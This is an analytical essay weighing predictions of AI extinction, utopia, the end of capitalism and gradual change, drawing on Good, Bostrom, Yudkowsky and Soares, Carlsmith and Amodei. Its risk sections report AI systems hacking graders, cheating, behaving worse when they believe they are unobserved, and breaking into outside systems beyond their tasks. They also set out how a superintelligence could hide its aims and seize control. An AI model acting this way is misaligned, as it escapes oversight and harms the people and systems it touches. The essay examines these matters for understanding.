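# Is AI an Existential Threat, a Route to Utopia or the Start of a New Society? The Competing Claims and Their Evidence

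## What are the competing claims, and where do they come from?

Several predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cannot all come true. Some researchers and company heads warn that it could kill everyone or take permanent control of the world. Others promise an end to disease and poverty. Marxist writers argue that automation will eventually break capitalism, and a group of academic sceptics expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity and the internet did.

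One person can hold more than one of these views. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, but also that companies must slow the pace at which they make their models more capable, because progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the systems. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of agents from the rival company OpenAI had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

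The two statements are consistent. A system that could squeeze decades of medical research into a few years could also do enormous damage if nobody controlled it, so a high estimate of AI's power raises both the promise and the danger. Amodei already held both views in early 2024, when, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25% and thought that otherwise things would go "really, really great". According to a Financial Express column, Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, is pursuing AI as potentially the greatest source of abundance, but told *The Economist* in July 2026 that humans would lose control in about ten years. The well-known scenario *AI 2027* includes both outcomes. As Axios' *Shield your eyes* summarises it, an all-out race between the United States and China ends in extinction, while in the alternative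 ending caution prevails and humanity reaches an abundant future. Because the same person can make both claims, it makes more sense to sort the claims than the people who make them.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses it that way, but others use it for more or less capable systems. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is better than Nobel-level experts in most fields, can act for long periods and can run in millions of copies. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a stricter definition, a mind at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

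These thresholds may be years apart, so people who give different dates may be predicting different levels of AI. In remarks that Axios quoted, Musk thought AI might be smarter than any single human within about a year, but smarter than all humans only by the 2030s.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers or users intend. Recursive self-improvement is AI speeding up the development of its own successors, which then speed up development further. Amodei says this is already starting at Anthropic and across the industry.

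### Five claims about where AI leads

The gravest claim is that AI could end humanity or permanently take control. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said in 2026, "We really do believe AI could kill all humans," the Financial Express reported. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing writers on AI risk, go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Such threats are usually called existential risks, a term that covers both extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world in which people live comfortably but can never take back control from machines would count.

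Another claim is that AI will bring utopia through science and abundance. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering "all of physics" would eventually become commonplace. In an essay the same year, Amodei made a narrower claim that is easier to check, that biology and medicine could make 50–100 years of progress in 5–10. The economic side of the vision is post-scarcity, in which most goods are so cheap that people don't need to work to get them. Some believers also support accelerationism, the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible because delay does more harm than it prevents. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that would have saved them wasn't built. But believers in the utopia disagree about how fast to go, and Amodei, who promises many of the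 same cures, wants to slow down.

Writers in a different literature claim that capitalism will end, and they share much of the technological optimism. Aaron Bastani, a British writer, argued in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that automation and cheap energy would make goods too plentiful for markets to ration sensibly. He differs from Altman mostly over who should own the machines. An older argument starts from Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that only human labour creates economic value, while machines pass on the value already in them. If that is right, an economy without workers has no source of profit. Even if capitalism failed, something would have to replace its prices. The socialist calculation problem is the argument that planners cannot allocate resources rationally without market prices, and some socialists hope that AI will solve it.

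Another group expects AI to transform society for better or worse, depending on who holds power in it. Its members have little else in common. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a manifesto arguing, in the Financial Express's summary, that fears about AI are overstated and that the bigger danger is control by a single entity or government. The essayist Ruby Thelot worries about the technologists themselves. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) asks who would get to enjoy a machine-made utopia, and expects it to be shared as badly as the earth's resources are now. A related idea is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. If the loss became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe by the definition above, so this claim overlaps with the gravest one.

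Finally, some people expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this position in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their argument rests largely on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, as distinct from its invention. A laboratory can produce a highly capable model in months, but hospitals and courts may need decades to reorganise around it.

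Not everyone who rejects the extinction claim agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense", but that view is compatible with expecting AI to transform everything else. Zuckerberg also plays down the danger, and he has promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Some of the five claims could be true together. Extinction would rule out the other four, but abundance could arrive with or without capitalism, and it could arrive slowly.

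### What will happen, what could happen, what would be good

Public arguments about AI mix up three questions, and some apparent disagreements disappear once the questions are separated. Hubinger says AI *could* kill all humans, while Huang says there is "zero chance AI will end the world by 2030". The Financial Express more or less sets these claims against each other, but both could be true if AI became a serious danger in 2035. The two men probably do disagree, but Hubinger is talking about what is possible, without giving a date, and Huang is predicting what will happen by 2030.

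The reverse mistake is to treat a warning as a prediction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, seemed to tell the BBC in September 2026 that it was not unreasonable to put the chance of AI killing humans above 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 15% expects humanity to survive, but can still think it reckless to continue on the current course.

Many of the promises are conditional as well. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome, assuming something else happens first, such as rapid AI progress. Amodei's "really, really great" was a conditional forecast because he assumed that AI doesn't destroy humanity. Anyone who quotes it without that condition leaves out most of its content.

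People can agree completely about the facts and still disagree about whether an outcome would be good. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to supersede biological life, and some people who fear extinction expect the same. But as the religion scholar Robert Geraci points out in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Moravec and like-minded writers thought the transition was morally good, partly because they believed human minds could move into the machines and live on. Measuring AI progress would not resolve this disagreement, because it depends on whether a copy of a person's mind is that person and whether a universe full of machine thought is worth having.

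### A shared ancestry

The promise and the warning both come from a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces a passage in which Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

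Chalmers later set the reasoning out as premises so that critics could see what they would have to deny. The premises are that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon be extended beyond the best humans, and that the resulting AI will soon be amplified into superintelligence. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are things like a nuclear war or a deliberate decision to stop. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity comparable across systems, which Chalmers admits someone might question.

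He adds a companion argument about speed, which he quotes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. Suppose designers double computing speed every two years of their own working time, and suppose AI systems become the designers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the whole endless series adds up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

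Chalmers acknowledges that the infinite speed at the end of that sum is physically impossible. He thinks a weaker form of the argument still holds, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

Good himself took both sides at different times. His paper opened with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Writers often quote his line that such a machine is the last invention humans need ever make, but leave out his condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a note Good wrote about himself in 1998, at the age of 82. He suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because he thought competition between countries would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

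Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the hopeful case in popular books published from 1988 to 2005. They argued that computer hardware would improve exponentially until machines matched and then overtook human minds, and that people would keep up by "uploading" themselves, copying their minds into machines. Uploaded people would be immortal and, with enough computing power, could even recreate the dead. Their civilisation would spread outward until, in Kurzweil's phrase, the universe was "waking up". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, credit Moravec and Kurzweil with setting the main direction for later writing of this kind.

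Two of the early forecasts came too soon. Good's deadline was 2000, and Yudkowsky's 1996 article, which he later disowned, predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2030, is still open. Chalmers, who was trying to be sober, wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. He may well prove to have been too cautious, since by July 2026 Hassabis was describing AGI as just a few years away.

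Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the predictions of catastrophe and utopia back together. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, had started out as a transhumanist, someone who thinks technology can overcome the limits of human bodies and lifespans. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* calls that movement "quasi-utopian". His book treats catastrophe as a plausible default outcome of superintelligence and compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. It also argues that a civilisation that got superintelligence right could put the resources of a large part of the universe to good use. Most of the book is about how to avoid the catastrophe and reach the better outcome.

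People who would later run AI companies joined this conversation early. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank about a year old, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with no media present. The goal, according to the institute's notice *AI conference* (2015), was to find research that would maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". The participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes Bostrom and Soares alongside Musk, Ilya Sutskever and the three founders of DeepMind. Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI later that year. The institute's open letter from January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, described the eradication of disease and poverty as "not unfathomable" and called for research on making AI systems do what people want. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists all three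 DeepMind founders, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the signatories.

The warning reached a mass audience on May 30, 2023, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton among the signatories and notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. A signature therefore shows only that the signer thought the risk real enough to deserve attention.

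### What the resemblance to religion shows

Readers have long noticed that popular predictions about AI follow a familiar story, in which a decaying world goes through an upheaval and becomes a paradise for those who survive. Geraci (2008) worked out the comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI*, finding three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, people need saving from bodies that fail and forget, cyberspace is the new kingdom, and uploading provides the new body.

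This seems right about where these books get their form, but Geraci did not offer it as a refutation. Geraci wrote in 2010 that the promises matter because they shape public discussion, "whether or not they are plausible".

Thelot matches AI warnings to a six-stage religious pattern that runs from a soiled world through prophecy and tribulation to utopia. Thelot infers that policymakers can give the warnings less weight, and that the warnings are mainly of interest for the old, buried fears they reveal. This doesn't follow. One of Thelot's own examples of the pattern is an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and asteroids do hit the earth. If true warnings fit the pattern as well as false ones, the fit doesn't help tell them apart. Moreover, Geraci's original finding was about promises of paradise, so if the resemblance discredited anything, it would discredit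 the promise of immortality before the warnings.

The resemblance still has some use as evidence. A story like this appeals to people who grew up in a culture full of such stories, so its popularity with them should count for little. Geraci's comparison with Japan strengthens the point. He found that robots there entered a culture with Shinto and Buddhist roots, that factories sometimes had Shinto priests perform rituals when the machines arrived, and that popular books on Japanese robotics lack the same apocalyptic drive. If people imagine such different futures for similar machines, some of the content must come from their culture rather than the engineering. I would discount the story's popularity more for some claims than for others.

 

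That discount applies most to the details that most resemble scripture, such as mind uploading and the perfect world afterwards, and much less to the bare claim that machines could come to outperform people.

Many prophecies of the end of the world have failed. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates, and Geraci makes a similar complaint about prophetic books in *Engineering Prophecies*. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weaker evidence against extinction itself, because if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Most of those prophets also relied on scripture, whereas Good's argument has a premise that engineers can test, that AI speeds up the development of better AI. Amodei reports that it has done so drastically since about the summer of 2026. His report is evidence of rapid progress, but concluding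 that AI will cause extinction or end disease takes further steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

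## How could AI kill everyone or take control permanently?

The main argument that AI could end humanity has five steps:

1. AI systems come to outperform people at the work that brings power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Developers build these systems to pursue goals, often over long periods.
3. Training doesn't reliably give the systems the goals that developers intended.
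4. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. People don't notice or correct the problem until the systems are too powerful to stop.

An AI could do any of this without hating people. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) relays Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's comparison with orangutans. Most people bear orangutans no ill will, but people still destroy their forests to use the land for something else.

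An AI takeover doesn't require a single dominant machine. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that no one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. Humans could end up in the same position among many competing AI systems.

### Near-certain doom or a serious risk

Yudkowsky and Soares think the later steps follow almost automatically once someone builds superintelligence. Lawfare quotes their thesis that if anyone builds it using anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They don't claim to know how this would happen. They compare a conflict with superintelligence to a game against the chess engine Stockfish, in which a person can't predict the engine's moves but can be confident of losing. They think humanity can still decide not to build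 superintelligence, and they cite the Cold War and ozone depletion as crises that people handled.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because both players start with the same pieces, so skill decides the game. In a real conflict, humans would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the off switches. Anyone arguing that AI could take over also has to show how far a large advantage in intelligence could overcome that head start.

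In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei defends a conditional version. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. But he argues that developers can't fully predict or control what training produces, and that some of the resulting strange behaviours will be coherent, persistent and destructive. In a system more capable than any human, that would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In his deliberately odd examples, a model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players.

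Amodei also criticises the near-certain version, saying that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof and tacitly assume that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. He argued that a system with a hundred goals will satisfy some of them with few resources, then put everything else it can get into the ones it can never fully satisfy, so it ends up behaving much like a system with one goal.

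Amodei's account is wrong on this point if it is meant to describe Yudkowsky and Soares. They imagine a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things" in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei names no opponents in the passage, so he may have had someone else in mind.

Amodei thinks models pick up humanlike characters from the human writing they train on, and that later training mostly selects among those characters and can also teach a model how to pursue its goals. On that view, a model might have scruples about how it reaches a goal. His critics expect such quirks to disappear as systems become more capable, because quirks get in the way of results. Nobody has a superhuman system to test this on, and I don't think the evidence from current models settles it.

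Other critics complain about the book itself. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of it but identifies two important premises that it never explicitly argues for. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, the company Mechanize treats the book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom, but objects that it offers parables where readers would expect evidence. That complaint was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because several steps in the argument have since become partly testable.

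### Outperforming people

The evidence has changed fastest on the first step. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year. The tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure is for work with checkable answers. Running a company or winning a war has no such answers, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to the kinds of power that the argument is about.

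The claim that AI will speed up its own development has had a more eventful year. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote on 30 November 2025 that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. He gave several reasons:

- Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off.
- Human researchers had come up with every major design advance.
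- Performance rose smoothly with computing power, with no sign of a sudden acceleration.
- Annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The last of these was never strong evidence, because gains on MMLU have to shrink as scores approach 100%. The others were reasonable when he wrote them. But in November 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In June, Amodei (2026) had already written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies.

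El Louadi could fairly reply that he was denying only *sustained, open-ended, autonomous* self-improvement, and that AI helping human researchers falls short of that. A doubling of speed wouldn't be an explosion unless each improvement made the next one come sooner, even as the remaining problems get harder and experiments still take time to run. His narrow claim may therefore be right, but his conclusion that progress depends entirely on human effort and money is out of date.

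The second step is that developers will build systems which pursue goals. A system has a goal in this sense if it keeps finding ways towards some result when obstacles appear, whether or not it has feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares give an early example from a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, but the model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task. Customers pay for this kind of persistence. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build planning systems, because collections of specialised tools might do the work instead. Companies now sell AI agents as a standard product, so that doubt has mostly gone.

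### Goals that nobody intended

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Training starts with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns an input into an output. An automated process adjusts each weight slightly, depending on whether it made the right answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. This produces a working system, but the engineers never specify its goals and can't read them off the weights afterwards.

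Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar because it led people to energy-rich food. Once people could control their environment, they invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides no energy. Similarly, if developers reward a model when people approve of its answers, the model might come to care about something correlated with approval rather than approval itself. The difference would only show once the model had far more control over its surroundings than it had in training.

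*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several small examples of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In one, the developers rewarded the wrong thing: an agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, the reward was fine, but an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests.

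Thorstad doubts that failures like these scale up to catastrophe, because most involve simple systems and modern language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence against the old worry that a superintelligence would take instructions too literally, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do. A model can describe the right action in a conversation and still take a different one midway through a long task. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When the company's researchers altered a test model's internal workings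 to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse.

He describes another experiment, in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it must be a "bad person", and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Anthropic fixed the problem by telling Claude that it was allowed to cheat in those environments, because this would help the company understand them. A small detail of training had a large effect that nobody intended, but the remedy was simple once researchers noticed the problem.

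Critics say that experiments like these entrap the model by creating a situation where misbehaviour is the natural response. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and adds that the cheating experiment used real production environments.

More direct evidence came in July 2026, when Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader, the program that scores its work, would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. As training made the model better at its tasks, it also made the model more likely to choose what the grader would reward.

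In the same month, the OpenAI swarm attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei reports that the agents also tried to hack the grader that evaluated them. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

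I think these incidents largely establish that capable systems will sometimes pursue goals, or use methods, that nobody authorised. But they don't show a wish to harm humanity or the ability to end it. The agents seem to have been trying to complete a task or get a good score, nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. He worries about the same behaviour in a stronger system, and thinks that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is an extrapolation, and humanity would survive the disaster it describes.

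### Reasons to seek power

The argument that unintended goals would lead to a struggle for control depends on two ideas that Bostrom (2012) set out. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system won't necessarily be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

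In their account, a superintelligence would want to survive, because it couldn't achieve anything after being shut down. It would also want more resources, better technology, and to stop people from building a rival. Because it couldn't control when people might build one, it could have reason to act early. It would hide all of this until it was safe from interference.

MIRI's *The problem* (2025), an introduction from the research institute Soares runs, adds that not knowing a superintelligence's goals is no reason to think good and bad outcomes equally likely. Most of the states of the world it could aim for would be incompatible with human life. This is true if one counts possible goals, but training doesn't pick from them at random. Developers push hard towards some goals and away from others, so the likelihood of a bad outcome depends on how close they get to the goals they intend.

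Thorstad has the most careful objection to this step. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument depends on the last claim, but most of the support is for the first. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He similarly argues that a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) doesn't establish catastrophic power-seeking. The result is meant to show that "most" reward functions, in a technical sense, favour keeping options open.

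Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that Thorstad doesn't rob banks because evolution and upbringing gave him scruples, and that an AI whose training went wrong might not have them. This seems right to me, but it makes the fourth step depend on how well training works. If training reliably produces systems that care about people, the usefulness of power is mostly harmless. If it doesn't, much of the danger depends on how badly it fails, since a system that slightly overvalues green tea (Thorstad's example) is misaligned but no threat to anyone.

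The risk also depends on whether a system's goals can ever be fully satisfied. Thorstad grants that an agent might care somewhat about human freedom and still let another goal outweigh it, if more resources always furthered that other goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have at least some open-ended preferences of this kind. Reward-seeking could be limited or open-ended. A model whose goal is a high score on today's task has little use for vast resources, but one whose goal is to guarantee high scores forever has a reason to take control of whatever produces them. Published results don't yet show which kind of goal training tends to produce in very capable systems.

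### Correcting the problem in time

People usually fix dangerous technology after it fails in small ways. Carlsmith expects some of this with AI, with early failures leading to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that humanity has so far declined to clone people. But he says correction could fail if AI improves too quickly for anyone to learn from the early failures, or if safety measures cost so much that careful companies fall behind careless ones. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release because it isn't yet strong enough to gain from misbehaving.

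The last possibility is why Yudkowsky and Soares put so little trust in testing. In a review titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares the problem to landing a space probe. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the craft enters the atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have been lost because of something they failed to anticipate. Similarly, a developer can test an AI system only while it is too weak to take over, but needs to know how it will behave once it is strong enough.

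One proposed safeguard is to have many AI systems keep each other in check. Amodei doubts this would be enough, because companies use similar training methods, so their systems could fail in similar ways at the same time. He puts more hope in a combination of training models to have a stable good character, examining their internal workings, monitoring them in use, and passing laws that bind the least responsible companies, which is the measure he worries about most.

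*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a fictional American company that finds evidence that its most advanced AI system is deceiving it. By then the system does most of the company's research, and the ending depends on how the company responds. In the ending where the AI race continues, the company keeps using the system, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins the trust of government and industry, and kills humanity once it no longer needs people. In the cautious ending, the company takes the system offline and rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read, but a small group of officials and executives ends up with an alarming amount of power.

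The scenario's two endings start from the same misaligned system and differ because of a human decision. By the end of 2025, its expected dates had moved back to around 2030 or somewhat later because progress had been slower than it described, but the proposed mechanism had not changed.

The 2026 incidents partially test whether people respond to warnings. People discovered what the agents had done, the companies disclosed it, and the head of one leading company began arguing for a slower pace. This supports Carlsmith's corrective loop. But the agents made little effort to hide, and AI research was speeding up at the same time.

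### What killing everyone would take

Even a hostile superintelligence would face physical obstacles. In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but they found it would be extremely hard, because humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. The researchers concluded that an AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, get help from people while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after humans were gone.

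An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because its computers need electricity, replacement parts and chips that people still supply. Carlsmith notes that a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. Developing new weapons or manufacturing methods also requires laboratories and physical experiments, which are hard to hide and take time however fast the designer thinks.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would understand this and wait. It could hire people for small, innocent-looking tasks and gradually build its own infrastructure. They point out that an AI with an account on X has collected more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking for money to hire a server. Raising money from strangers is much easier than running a secret supply chain, and a plan that takes years gives people more time to notice it. But people are automating factories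 and power grids for their own reasons, so the obstacles that RAND describes will probably shrink even if no AI tries to remove them.

The obstacles also matter less for permanent loss of control than for extinction. A system that controlled the economy and the weapons wouldn't need to kill everyone to stay in control, and under gradual disempowerment people might hand over much of that control themselves.

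Humans could also use an obedient AI to kill on a huge scale. Amodei is most concerned about biological weapons. He argues that people who are able to make one today usually have a career and a stable life, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. An AI that could guide anyone through the work would remove that protection. This danger doesn't depend on misalignment, and weaker systems could pose it. But the arithmetic about survivors applies here too, so it is easier to see how this would kill millions than how it would kill everyone.

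### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith tried to put numbers on the whole argument in 2021. He gave a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, each time assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
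| Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives the overall estimate:

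0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

The estimate depends heavily on the two 40% figures, which cover how hard alignment is and whether a costly failure would grow into a total one. Doubling both raises it to about 21%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the claims, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he asked readers not to rely too heavily on the numbers.

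In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two claims look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, and setting both their probabilities to 100% while leaving the others unchanged gives about 10%. This isn't a current forecast, because the events of 2026 are relevant to the other claims too.

Yudkowsky objects to the whole method because, he argues in a passage reproduced in *The multiple stage fallacy*, anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things that Donald Trump would need to do and got a low probability for something that then happened. People hesitate to give any single step more than about 80%, and ten steps at 80% multiply to only 11%. They also find it hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI had already done a trillion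 dollars of damage by seeking power, for example, the final loss of control should look much more likely than it does now.

Carlsmith had raised these problems himself, along with the fact that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his claims were false. He tried a version with three claims and again got about 5%, although he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also said his estimate might be too high, because most of the people he talked to about AI were already worried about it and because very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong.

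Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account. Even if someone has already built superintelligence, so that only the last four claims remain, a person would need to give those claims an average of nearly 99% each to be 95% sure of catastrophe by this route. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the claims aren't independent, because they all follow from building something much smarter than people without knowing how to shape its goals. Their confidence therefore depends mainly on the third step, where experiments so far show training going wrong in ways that researchers have sometimes been able to fix.

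## How could AI create a utopia?

The cases for utopia and for catastrophe both start from the assumption that AI systems will come to outperform people at science and engineering. The case for utopia also requires that the systems do what people want.

The most detailed version is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He defines powerful AI as a system whose millions of copies would work 10 to 100 times faster than a person and could order materials, control robots and direct laboratory staff. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He sets aside when powerful AI will arrive and asks what it could achieve in the 5–10 years afterwards if everything goes right. He used the same definition when he wrote about the dangers in 2026, so his best and worst cases are about the same technology.

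### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much, and an economist would say that the marginal return to pilots has fallen. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He lists five things that limit the answer:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments take months, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
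- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would have the same problem.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten days to a forecast, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, which both work.
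- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Because of these limits, he doesn't expect powerful AI to transform the world in days. He also rejects the opposite view, that better-than-human intelligence would add little, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. Most of the limits also loosen with time, and only the physical laws are absolute. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or it might design a better particle accelerator.

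### From one discovery a year to ten

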